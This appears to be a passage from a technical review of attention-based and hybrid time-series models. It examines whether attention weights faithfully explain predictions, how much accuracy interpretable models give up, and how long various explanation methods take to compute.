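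The paper shows the weights without testing their faithfulness. Past sales had the largest weight among the past inputs for forecasting grocery sales (a median of 0.324), and attention peaked at daily intervals for electricity and road traffic. These patterns make sense, so the weights are plausible as explanations. Replacing the input-dependent selection weights with fixed ones raised one measure of error by 4.1% on average, so the selection stage helps the forecasts, but this doesn't establish that the variables with the largest weights matter most.

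He and Chiang (2024) came closer to a test with *TFT-multi*, which adapts the design to forecast five vital signs in intensive care. Drugs that raise blood pressure had the largest weight (0.192) among the inputs that vary over time. The researchers reran the model for patients who had received these drugs, first as if the drug had been on the whole time and then as if it had been off. The model predicted higher blood pressure with the drug, as expected.

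He and Chiang report the difference as an average rise of 3.67. However, the p-value beside it matches a test statistic of 3.67, so the actual rise is unclear. The average error was nearly the same with the true drug record (7.44), the drug always on (7.47) and the drug always off (7.46). The model's accuracy apparently depended very little on its top-ranked variable. He and Chiang did not repeat the experiment with lower-ranked variables, so it cannot confirm or refute the ranking.

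Researchers still present these weights as explanations. In *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025) say that the design provides scientific insight by identifying the key variables behind river flow. Their attention maps come from a task that an LSTM performs about equally well without attention. On 531 river catchments in the United States, the median score on a standard measure of fit was 0.821 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer and 0.820 for the LSTM.

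### Encoders that mix less or forget less

Other researchers left attention alone and changed the encoder. Mohankumar and colleagues, who had found that an LSTM's hidden states are often very similar, tried two ways of keeping them distinct. The Orthogonal LSTM takes each new state $\hat h_t$ and subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier states, $\bar h_t$:

$$h_t=\hat h_t-\frac{\hat h_t^{\top}\bar h_t}{\bar h_t^{\top}\bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

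The Diversity LSTM keeps the standard LSTM equations and adds a training penalty on the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean hidden state. The table compares it with an ordinary LSTM.

| Task | Similarity of states, ordinary / Diversity | Correlation of attention with gradients, ordinary / Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.68 / 0.20 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.79 |
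| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.61 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.76 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.48 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.70 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.56 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.51 |

The correlation rose on every task except the last. Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate program to find a short set of words from which each model could still make its prediction. On film-review sentences, the share of attention on those words rose from 35% to 62%, even though the sets were shorter. Attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

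These are among the largest gains from any of the remedies, and most of them concern the input words. The accompanying erasure test is weaker evidence because it removed hidden states rather than input words. Hidden states can be distinct without describing the words at their own positions. For example, an encoder could store each word's information one position late, so that $h_t$ describes word $t-1$. Its states could be distinct, and erasing the most attended one could be enough to change the decision, yet every cell of the heatmap would be matched to the wrong word. The Orthogonal LSTM even uses all the earlier states to compute each new one.

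Tutek and Šnajder went after this connection directly. One of their methods appends the word's own vector $e_t$ to its hidden state, and another adds the two together. A third penalises the distance between them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

A very large $\delta$ would force each state to equal its word's vector, leaving no mixing. Appending the word's vector guarantees much less, since the readout can ignore the appended vector and use the mixed state.

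Their last method hides 15% of the words during training and trains the encoder to predict them from the rest of the text. This should help the states retain information about words, but predicting a hidden word from its neighbours also encourages the encoder to mix information between words. Tutek and Šnajder conclude that such training makes attention more credible as an explanation. However, they define faithful attention as attention to words that a human reader would judge relevant, which is plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

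Another problem is that an LSTM forgets early inputs in a long series. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) showed that the gradient from the final output back to an early input shrinks at every step, at a rate that depends on the forget gate. If the gate keeps 90% each time, an input 70 steps back retains about 0.06% of its effect. The paper's remedy is to put attention before the LSTM. At each step, the network computes weighted sums of all the raw inputs so far and passes those to the LSTM instead of the current input alone, so every input has a short path to the final output.

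They tested it on artificial records of 100 variables by 100 steps, each with a planted block, and scored how much each model's gradient maps overlapped with the records' values. When the block was in the middle, an ordinary LSTM classified 98.6% of records correctly, but its map scored 0.000. An LSTM followed by attention, the usual hybrid, scored 0.048, and the new design scored 0.124. Even a perfect map would score below 1, because the records contain noise outside the block.

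The scores are for gradients, so they provide no evidence that the new attention weights are good explanations. Those weights apply to raw inputs, but the model computes a new set at every step, and an LSTM then mixes the results. Preventing forgetting this way also adds mixing, since each step now receives a blend of all the inputs so far. An ordinary attention layer placed on top would probably produce a worse heatmap.

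### Changing what the model learns to use

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, keep the network's architecture and change its training. For each record, they find the inputs with the smallest gradients, replace them with random values, and penalise any difference between the model's outputs for the two versions. The model learns to do without inputs that its gradients rank low. They report higher precision and recall on time series and less forgetting in recurrent networks. Changing the model to suit the explanation method seems a legitimate way to make an explanation truer, but here it again improves explanations based on gradients, not attention weights.

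Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, trains models to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their attention weights. Kitada motivates this by crediting Jain and Wallace with finding that small changes to attention cause large errors, but their main result was that large changes often made little difference. Tutek and Šnajder, by contrast, count it in a model's favour if changing the weights changes the decision. Kitada's example heatmap looks cleaner after the training, but it may only be more plausible, without explaining the decision any better.

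The most thorough tests of a training remedy come from Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. Their method, Task-Scaling, learns a score $s_x$ for every word in the vocabulary, regardless of context, and multiplies it into the weighted sum:

$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i\,s_{x_i}\,h_i$$

They trained models on five datasets with five encoders, deleted the top-ranked word from each text, and counted how often the decision changed. The table shows the results for the simplest version of the method.

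| Encoder | Ranked by weight, without / with Task-Scaling | Ranked by weight times gradient, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 6.2% / 4.8% | 8.3% / 12.8% |
| GRU (a simpler recurrent network) | 6.2% / 5.7% | 8.3% / 14.2% |
| Convolutional | 9.3% / 6.2% | 13.9% / 14.7% |
| None (each word separately) | 8.0% / 6.0% | 13.7% / 14.6% |
| BERT | 4.8% / 6.2% | 5.7% / 8.0% |

With four of the five encoders, the raw weights became worse at picking the most important word. This may be because a word's influence now depends on $\alpha_i s_{x_i}$, so the model can give an important word a modest weight and a large score. The gains appear when the weights are multiplied by the gradient, which takes the score into account. A hospital that adopted the method but still displayed raw weights could get a worse heatmap.

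Raw weights did somewhat better on a second measure, the share of words that must be removed before the decision changes. For the LSTM, this share fell from 56% to 48% with raw weights and from 44% to 20% with weight times gradient. In hospital discharge summaries, the average number of words that had to be removed fell from about 220 to 44 with weight times gradient.

Some of this improvement comes from a change in the model more than in the explanation. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that other methods, such as integrated gradients, also needed fewer deletions on the retrained models in most cases, so Task-Scaling evidently makes decisions depend on fewer words. In their main comparison, weight times gradient beat three other methods in 40 of 50 cases, but the comparison was uneven because only weight times gradient had the benefit of Task-Scaling. Task-Scaling would also need a different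 version for sensor data, because a reading such as a blood pressure of 83 has no entry in a vocabulary.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention as an explanation when other methods measure an input's influence directly. The results for Task-Scaling make this question hard to avoid, because a designer who has to compute gradients anyway loses the main practical advantage of attention weights.

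### Sparse attention

A softmax never gives a step a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, often does, because it picks the valid set of weights closest to the raw scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p\in\Delta}\lVert p-z\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of all non-negative weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0 and 0, whereas softmax would give all three steps some weight. A heatmap of the sparse weights is easier to read because it has only one bright cell.

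A weight of zero guarantees that the step's hidden state adds nothing to the context vector. It doesn't guarantee that the step's input had no effect. In the three-step encoder that carries forward 90% of its state, sparse weights of 0, 0 and 1 give

$$c=h_3=0.81x_1+0.9x_2+x_3$$

The heatmap shows only step 3, although the first two inputs have 63% of the total coefficient. A zero weight also doesn't mean that the step could never have mattered, because a different reading there might have raised its score enough to give it a nonzero weight.

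Meister and colleagues tested whether sparsity makes attention weights explain more. In LSTM classifiers, switching from softmax to sparsemax barely changed how many words influenced each hidden state. Their measure of this spread, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.02 for both long film reviews and film-review sentences. When they used an adjustable version of sparsemax on the long reviews, attention agreed less with the inputs' influence as the weights became sparser.

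Meister and colleagues suspect that the encoder responds to sparse attention by spreading information over different states. Part of the decline may be an artefact, because a ranking with many weights tied at zero cannot match a complete ranking perfectly. They mention that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparsity helpful under another measure, but nothing in their own experiments supports the idea that sparser weights explain a model's decisions more faithfully.

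More recent work makes attention sparse throughout a Transformer. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Lei and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of active attention links while keeping performance at the level of an ordinary model, and Draye and colleagues (2026) adapted the technique to language models that had already been trained.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example with two Transformers that both add two-digit numbers correctly. The ordinary one spreads its attention widely, while the sparse one attends first to the digits it has to add and then to the carried digit, if there is one.

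In a Transformer, information moves between positions only through attention. Removing attention links in every layer therefore limits how information mixes across positions, and with few enough links a person can follow the remaining routes from input to output. The links still don't show whether an input raised or lowered the result. In a hybrid with an LSTM beneath the attention layers, the LSTM can still mix information across all the steps, however few links the attention layers keep.

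## How much accuracy an interpretable model gives up

In Serrano and Smith's erasure tests, attention weights were most reliable in the models without an encoder, which were also less accurate. The table gives the percentage of texts that the sentence-level models classified correctly.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Convolutional encoder | No encoder | Loss without an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
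| Amazon reviews | 56.9 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 5.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 63.0 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 4.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 50.3 | 48.9 | 46.1 | 4.2 |
| Yahoo questions | 74.6 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 1.5 |

The scores are low partly because each task had five or ten possible ratings, or ten possible topics. Each figure comes from one trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the models with a single layer of attention over words show much the same pattern, with losses of 3.2 to 6.4 points.

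### Why the loss varies

Without an encoder, a word's hidden state and attention score depend on that word alone. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words, so the model computes the same context vector for both and gives them the same rating. Reviews contain many phrases whose meaning depends on word order. But a question that mentions goalkeepers is about sport wherever the word appears, which is probably why the Yahoo models lost the least accuracy.

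The convolutional encoder recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on each of the three sets of reviews. Its five-word span lets it respond to "not good" as a unit. It also mixes information across words less than a recurrent encoder does, so a short convolution is a reasonable compromise between accuracy and interpretability.

Word order may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, since removing the encoder also makes the network smaller. The decision must then be based on the word vectors alone, and Serrano and Smith point out that this is hardest for Amazon, which has by far the most documents per distinct word. Training a recurrent model on shuffled words would help separate the two effects.

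Sensor data raise the same problem. A blood pressure that falls from 120 to 100 to 80 over three hours is an emergency, while the same readings in reverse are a recovery. A model that processes each hour separately and has no record of the time gives both patients the same score. The designer could restore the encoder or add the change since the previous hour as another input. The second option keeps the model easy to follow, but somebody has to know in advance that the change matters.

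### The argument that structured data need no black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers can often use an interpretable model instead of a black box without losing accuracy. A black box is a model too complicated for anyone to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin says deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules on structured data, which are tables whose columns mean something by themselves, such as age or lowest blood pressure.

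In Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid, for example, the records included cable accounts from the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, and the team gained much more by using the simple models to find and correct mistakes in the data. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information, but three rules about age and past crimes predict about as well.

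Later work tries to explain why this happens. *Rashomon sets*, which take their name from a phrase of the statistician Leo Breiman, contain all the models in a class $F$ that are almost as good as the best one, $f^*$:

$$R(\theta)=\{f\in F:\; L(f)\le L(f^*)+\theta\}$$

Here $L$ is the error and $\theta$ is the tolerance. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that, under suitable assumptions, a large enough set must contain a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simpler one within a distance $\delta$, meaning that their outputs are close. If the set contains a complex model and every model within $\delta$ of it, it also contains that simpler model, which is therefore almost as accurate as $f^*$.

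Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that sets of about equally good models are often large because of noise. If two patients with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly. Complex models fit random variation in the training data and do badly on new patients, so designers restrict themselves to simpler classes, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the mathematics of this process.

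An easy check, suggested in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is to run several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, a simple and accurate model is more likely to exist. Credit data from the American scoring company FICO are an example. FICO released them for a competition to explain black boxes, because the organisers thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree for these data that is right about 72% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the best deep learning and boosted tree models.

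The theorem guarantees only that a simple model exists, which limits its use to anyone choosing a model for a hospital. Finding that model can take a lot of computation. A function that is mathematically simple, such as a lower-degree polynomial, can also still mean nothing to a nurse.

### Raw signals, images and text

A simple model is least likely to come close to a complex model's accuracy when the inputs are raw signals. An additive model, for example, learns one curve per input and adds up the results. In a heart recording, the 500th sample might fall on the peak of a beat for one patient and between beats for another, so no single curve for that sample can be right for both. The useful information is in the shape that neighbouring samples form together, which a convolution can find wherever it occurs.

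Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey, says that extra complexity can improve accuracy under somewhat different conditions, when the true function is complex and there are enough well-spread data to learn it.

Noise and raw inputs don't always occur together in the tasks given to hybrid models. Classifying a heartbeat involves raw inputs but little noise, because the type of heartbeat is largely visible in the recording, so a deep encoder should be worth having. Whether a patient will develop sepsis in six hours is much less certain, and many of the inputs are already meaningful measurements, so Rudin's argument should apply better there. Removing the Transformer blocks from the sepsis model described earlier hardly changed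 its performance, which is consistent with this.

A designer can also turn a raw signal into structured data, for example by measuring the width of each heartbeat and the gap before the next. A simple model may then do well, but the data leave out any warning sign that nobody thought to measure.

### Measured gaps in hospital data

*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) compares four ways of predicting how long a patient will stay in intensive care, using 217 variables from the first 24 hours of 21,023 admissions. It measures accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in length of stay that a model accounts for in new patients.

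| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Linear model with few variables (lasso) | 0.19 |
| Single decision tree | 0.21 |
| Ten rules extracted from boosted trees | 0.31 |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.32 |

An interpretable model loses 0.13 or 0.01 in accuracy here, depending on which one the researcher tries. The result comes from one random split of the data, but such a large difference between the lasso and the ten rules is unlikely to be due to chance. The rules come from the boosted trees, which shows that a black box can help researchers build a simpler model to replace it.

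Other comparisons find small gaps too. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which collections of decision trees were only slightly more accurate than interpretable models. A study of public policy data in the same review found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an additive model had an AUC of 0.900 and a black box 0.917. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so the black box ranked about 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. Contrary to Rudin, the paper recommends keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards. To measure what this loses, it builds a new predictor from the explanations alone and compares its accuracy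 with the black box's. On the paper's datasets, the new predictor was only slightly less accurate.

That is a useful test, but it has two weaknesses for hybrid models. First, the loss comes from dependence between inputs, and the paper's estimate of 1% to 2% of $R^2$ assumes the correlations typical of tabular data. Blood pressure readings from neighbouring hours are far more strongly correlated. Second, Rudin had pointed out that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions from different inputs. A formula based on race might match the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history, because these are correlated with race, but it would misdescribe how that model works.

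The most direct clinical evidence on attention itself is in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. The researchers trained StageNet (a recurrent model), StageNet with an attention layer, and a Transformer to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Task and measure | Recurrent | Recurrent with attention | Transformer |
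|---|---|---|---|
| Death, AUC | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Death, precision-recall area | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.613 |
| Ketoacidosis, AUC | 0.860 | 0.845 | 0.840 |
| Ketoacidosis, precision-recall area | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.108 |
| Ketoacidosis, F1 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.094 |
| Length of stay, accuracy | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.3% |

The precision-recall area summarises what share of alarms are correct as the model catches more cases. The researchers conclude that adding attention does no harm, and most of these measures changed little. On ketoacidosis, however, F1 fell by two thirds. The precision-recall area hardly moved, so probably the model ranked patients about as well as before and the alarm cut-off had become unsuitable. A hospital would still need to notice this and reset the cut-off.

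None of these studies compares an additive model with an attention hybrid on the same hourly records. The accuracy lost by replacing a hybrid with an additive model is therefore less certain than the accuracy lost by adding attention to a recurrent network.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Weak baselines are the most common problem, and they can favour either kind of model. Rudin objects to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. But it is hard to pick a good interpretable model in advance. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. A modern kind of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best at predicting a number, but no method led consistently at choosing between two classes. A fair comparison of alarm models therefore has to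 try several interpretable designs.

Tuning matters as much. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, ran 16 kinds of model on 51 tables, with up to 200 settings for each. CatBoost, a form of boosted trees, ranked first when they picked the best setting for each model. When they instead averaged several settings of the same model, three others overtook it. Testing each setting on a single held-out portion of the data also changed the ranking. A researcher who tunes a new hybrid for weeks and runs the boosted trees once, with default settings, could easily produce a lead out of nothing. (TabArena leaves out data that depend on time, so its own ranking can't settle the matter for hybrids.)

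*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) has several of these faults. It compares four models that set alarm thresholds for mobile-phone cells, training on seven days of data and testing on three, with one random seed and no hyperparameter tuning. The average $R^2$ was −31.03 for boosted trees, 0.32 for a hybrid of convolutions, LSTM and attention, 0.44 for a Transformer, and 0.73 for the paper's own design. Always guessing the average would score about 0, so there was a serious problem with the boosted trees.

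The paper attributes the trees' large errors on the permitted minutes of inactivity to an unusually bad day in the test data, which went beyond anything in training. The errors don't seem to fit that explanation. Their average was 143.3 minutes and their root mean squared error was 144.0, which can be so close only if nearly every error was about the same size, on quiet days as well as bad ones. A constant offset, perhaps from a mistake in scaling, seems more likely. On two of the four thresholds, the same trees were the best model, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 against 0.57 and 0.58 for the paper's design.

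The comparison also omits an obvious competitor, a one-line rule that calculates the audit length directly. The correct length in these data is the number of the next eight hours with more than five minutes of inactivity, limited to between 2 and 8. Hourly inactivity is among the inputs, so the rule could reproduce most of the answers exactly. The paper's small p-values do not make the comparison more convincing, because they describe one training run, and each day of each cell appears 24 times in the test.

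Even a fair comparison can use the wrong measure. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a sepsis model from the software company Epic that had passed internal tests. When outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63, and it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised the model. AUC also doesn't account for the cut-off a hospital chooses. In one set of diabetes records, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that shifting the cut-off reversed up to 49% of decisions.

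### When an earlier alarm is worth more than accuracy

AUC and accuracy usually ignore how much warning an alarm gives. Suppose two models monitor 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis, and each hour of earlier treatment saves one septic patient in a hundred.

| | Hybrid | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases detected | 80 | 78 |
| False alarms | 90 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 87.8% |
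| Average warning | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Expected lives saved | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The hybrid does better on detections, false alarms and accuracy, but the additive model saves almost four times as many lives. If a nurse spends 20 minutes on each false alarm, the additive model's ten extra ones take a little over three hours. Ignoring false alarms, the additive model would make up for the hybrid's two extra detections if its average warning were just 1.5 minutes longer, at 61.5 minutes instead of 60.

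The benefit of treatment may not grow steadily with warning time. If staff needed two hours to prepare the treatment, an alarm one hour ahead would come after the kind of deadline that Horvitz and Seiver describe, and the hybrid would save almost no lives.

The figures could be reversed, with the flexible model warning earlier. But a flexible model can be accurate and still warn late if it relies on treatments that doctors have already ordered, as Kaji and colleagues' network may have done with antibiotics. A doctor reading a short list of rules would see the antibiotic variable at once and could ask for it to be removed. Removing it would lower the measured accuracy but make the alarm more useful.

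### Passing on the hard cases

A hospital can use different models for different patients. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) proposes letting an interpretable model decide the cases that don't need a black box and sending the rest to the black box. Researchers call these systems hybrid models too, although their parts are separate models rather than layers of one network. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) defines the transparency of such a system as the share of cases that the interpretable part decides.

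Suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are easy, and that a set of rules and a black box each get 40 of them wrong. On the 200 hard cases, the rules make 60 errors and the black box 40. The rules alone are 90% accurate and the black box alone is 92% accurate. Using the rules for the easy cases and the black box for the hard ones is also 92% accurate, with a transparency of 80%.

Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, build this choice into the training of a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree $T$ either gives an answer or passes the case on, and training looks for a tree with a low value of

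$$\tau\,(|T|-1)+\sum_i\Big(\mathbf 1[\hat y_i\ne y_i]+\eta\,\mathbf 1[T(x_i)=\text{defer}]\Big)$$

The first term adds $\tau$ for every split, where $|T|$ is the number of leaves. The sum adds 1 for each error and $\eta$ for each case passed on. In the example, passing on 200 cases avoids 20 errors, so it lowers the total if $\eta$ is below 0.1, ignoring any change in the number of splits.

The cases that the first tree passes on go to a second small tree, which can pass some of them on again. In one example, on a bicycle dataset, two trees with 13 leaves in total decide most cases and send the rest to boosted trees. Heile and colleagues report that such sequences match the accuracy of large collections of trees while one or a few small trees handle most cases. They present the method as a remedy for datasets where a gap in accuracy remains, which is a concession to Rudin's critics.

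Ferry and colleagues likewise report that their partly transparent system performed as well as a black box alone, and sometimes better, on datasets about reoffending, income and employment. They also found an earlier method hard to control. On the reoffending data, a user who wanted at least 50% transparency would have had to accept about 75% in half of the training runs, perhaps with more errors than necessary. Their own method enforces the minimum during training.

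The drawback of all these systems is that they leave the difficult cases unexplained. In the example, the black box decides a fifth of the cases and makes half of the errors. In real systems, Heile and colleagues found that the black box's error rate on the cases it received could be more than ten times the simple model's rate on the cases it kept. This is partly because a tree tends to send the black box cases that it did well on in training only because it had memorised them. To reduce this problem, the researchers also train the black box on cases close to the ones it will receive.

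Both groups used collections of decision trees as the black box. If a hospital used an attention hybrid instead, its staff would see heatmaps only for the patients whom simple rules could not classify. The hospital would have to run its erasure tests on those patients alone, since a good average result across all patients could hide poor explanations for this group.

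## How long it takes to compute an explanation

When a decision can't wait, the best argument for showing attention weights is that the model already computes them to produce its output. Some fast implementations of attention never store the weights, however, so a program has to compute them again before it can draw a heatmap. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) found that even with this extra step, its attention-based explanations took less than half as long as one run of an eight-billion-parameter language model. Methods that measure influence directly take longer, by anywhere from a few milliseconds to several weeks.

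### Counting model runs

The delay depends mostly on how often a method has to run the model. Suppose that one run of Abdullah's jet-engine model takes 5 ms, and that a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes 10 ms. A window has 30 cycles with 17 variables each, or 510 readings. With one calculation at a time, an engineer would wait this long:

| Explanation | Extra work | Time |
|---|---|---|
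| Attention weights | None | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 backward pass | 10 ms |
| Leave-one-out, by cycle | 30 runs | 150 ms |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 runs and 50 backward passes | 750 ms |
| Exact Shapley values, eight groups of inputs | 256 runs | 1.28 s |
| Sampled Shapley values, 30 cycles in ten random orders | 300 runs | 1.5 s |
| Leave-one-out, by reading | 510 runs | 2.55 s |
| Exact Shapley values, 30 cycles | 1.07 billion runs | 62 days |

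Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of inputs, so each additional input doubles the time. Putting related sensors into eight groups makes the calculation feasible, but the importance can then be attributed only to a group, not to a single sensor. Sampling random orders of the inputs also reduces the time, but the results vary a little each time.

The table assumes a single reference value for missing readings. Filling the gaps with readings from 100 real engines and averaging the results increases the time for leave-one-out by cycle from 150 ms to 15 s.

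Except for the one in the last row, these delays are too short to matter for most engine forecasts, but only those in the first two rows are short enough for a network controller that has to act every 50 ms.

Batching can greatly shorten the wait because the altered windows don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many of them at once. If it could process 30 windows in the time of one, leave-one-out by cycle would take about 5 ms. In *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026) timed an explanation that needs 260 gradient calculations, for a recurrent model that monitors server temperatures. On a Tesla T4 GPU, the explanation took 2,626 ms without batching and 63 ms with it.

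The amount of work stays the same, though, so batching helps only while the processor has spare capacity and memory. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, ran several language models on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory and sent them four requests at a time. One model answered nearly three times as many requests per second as when it received them one at a time, and another hardly sped up. The largest, which didn't fit in the card's memory, got slower.

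### Explaining a forecast of electricity demand

*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) compared several explanations on the same task. Its models forecast a German grid operator's load for each of the next 168 hours, using 2,184 inputs that describe the past week's load, the calendar and the weather.

The standard method, permutation SHAP, estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders in which inputs can be added. Hertel and colleagues used ten orders, each forwards and backwards, and filled in the missing inputs with 100 samples from the data. One explanation took 4,368,000 model runs and 484 s. Their Transformer took about 0.01 s per forecast, so making the runs one at a time would have taken about 12 hours.

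They then put the inputs into 13 groups, one for each past day's load and one for each of the six other variables. This cut the number of runs to 26,000 and the time to 3.54 s.

Their own model, SHAPformer, also works without the samples. Training hides each group with a 50% probability, so the model learns to forecast from the rest. To explain a forecast, it sets the attention weights on the absent groups to zero. It can evaluate all 8,192 combinations of the 13 groups in 0.60 s, which gives exact Shapley values for the groups.

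| Model and explanation | Forecast error | Training time (Transformer = 1) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, permutation SHAP | 263.1 MW | 1 | 484 s |
| Transformer, SHAP over groups | 263.1 MW | 1 | 3.54 s |
| SHAPformer, exact SHAP over groups | 265.9 MW | 13 | 0.60 s |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, selection weights | 390.8 MW | 7 | 0.03 s |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the fastest to explain because it produces its weights on the variables along with the forecast. But its forecasts were no better than those of boosted trees with default settings, which had an error of 387.0 MW. Some of its error came just before Christmas, because its attention could not use the holidays later in the week when forecasting the first days.

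SHAPformer lost only about 1% in accuracy. Most of its speed comes from needing fewer runs, since each run took roughly 0.1 ms with all three SHAP methods. That advantage disappears quickly as the number of groups grows. With 20 groups there would be about a million combinations, and an explanation would take over a minute. On a second, artificial dataset, with one more variable and a larger model, SHAPformer already took 21.9 s, while sampling over groups took 7.8 s. It also can't explain an operator's existing model, which would have to be replaced with SHAPformer.

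Hertel and colleagues knew the formula that generated the load in the artificial dataset, so they could compute SHAP values for the formula itself and compare the models' explanations with them. SHAPformer's importance scores were close to these values, except that they were too low for the month. The Temporal Fusion Transformer has separate sets of scores for past and future inputs. Neither set resembled the formula's SHAP values, nor did any weighted combination of the two.

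This is evidence against the fast scores, with some reservations. As in other tests with planted answers, an accurate model might use the data differently, for example by working out the hour of day from last week's load. SHAPformer also had an advantage because it was trained to forecast from incomplete inputs, which is very close to how the researchers calculated the planted answer. The Temporal Fusion Transformer also gave some importance to two variables of pure noise, but a softmax always gives every input some weight.

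### Measured delays in other systems

In faster systems, the methods can differ by only milliseconds. *XAI-on-RAN* (Basaran and Dressler, 2025) used an LSTM to predict the download speed of a phone on a mobile robot, and ran it on an NVIDIA A100, a powerful data-centre GPU. A prediction took 5.2 ms. Processing the attention weights for display added 0.6 ms, and attention combined with integrated gradients at five points added 2.8 ms. SHAP with 16 samples would have added about 15 ms, based on an offline measurement. The network's control loop runs every 10 to 100 ms, so even SHAP would sometimes have been fast enough.

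They measured faithfulness by checking how well each explanation, used as a simple linear formula, reproduced the model's outputs for similar inputs. Integrated gradients did best in all their results. They describe attention as the least faithful of the three, but in their paired comparison integrated gradients scored 0.17 higher than attention and 0.41 higher than SHAP, which would make SHAP the least faithful. Attention was only 2.2 ms faster than integrated gradients.

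*Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (Saleh and Tabatabaei, 2026) reports similar times for an LSTM that detects falls from the positions of 25 joints over 100 video frames. On an RTX 3070 Ti, a consumer graphics card, the model took 4.8 ms to classify a clip, and SHAP took another 12 to 20 ms to explain the result. The model could run only three or four times in a row in that time, so computing SHAP values for 7,500 inputs must depend on batching or an approximation. The clips came from a benchmark dataset, and the times don't include finding the joints in the video.

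Their method also averages each frame's SHAP values with those of the two frames before it and the two after it. This is easy with a finished clip, but in live use the system would have to either delay the latest frame's explanation until two more frames arrived or compute the average without them.

A slower explanation isn't necessarily better. In the data-centre study, integrated gradients from a zero reference took 13 ms, SHAP with 100 samples took 31 ms, and LIME took 283 ms. The method that Rajkumar and colleagues chose for their system took 59 ms. This method is meant to explain why the anomaly score changed since the last reading, so they masked the inputs it ranked highest and checked whether the change got smaller. On average the change got slightly larger, while masking the top inputs from SHAP or zero-reference integrated gradients made it smaller.

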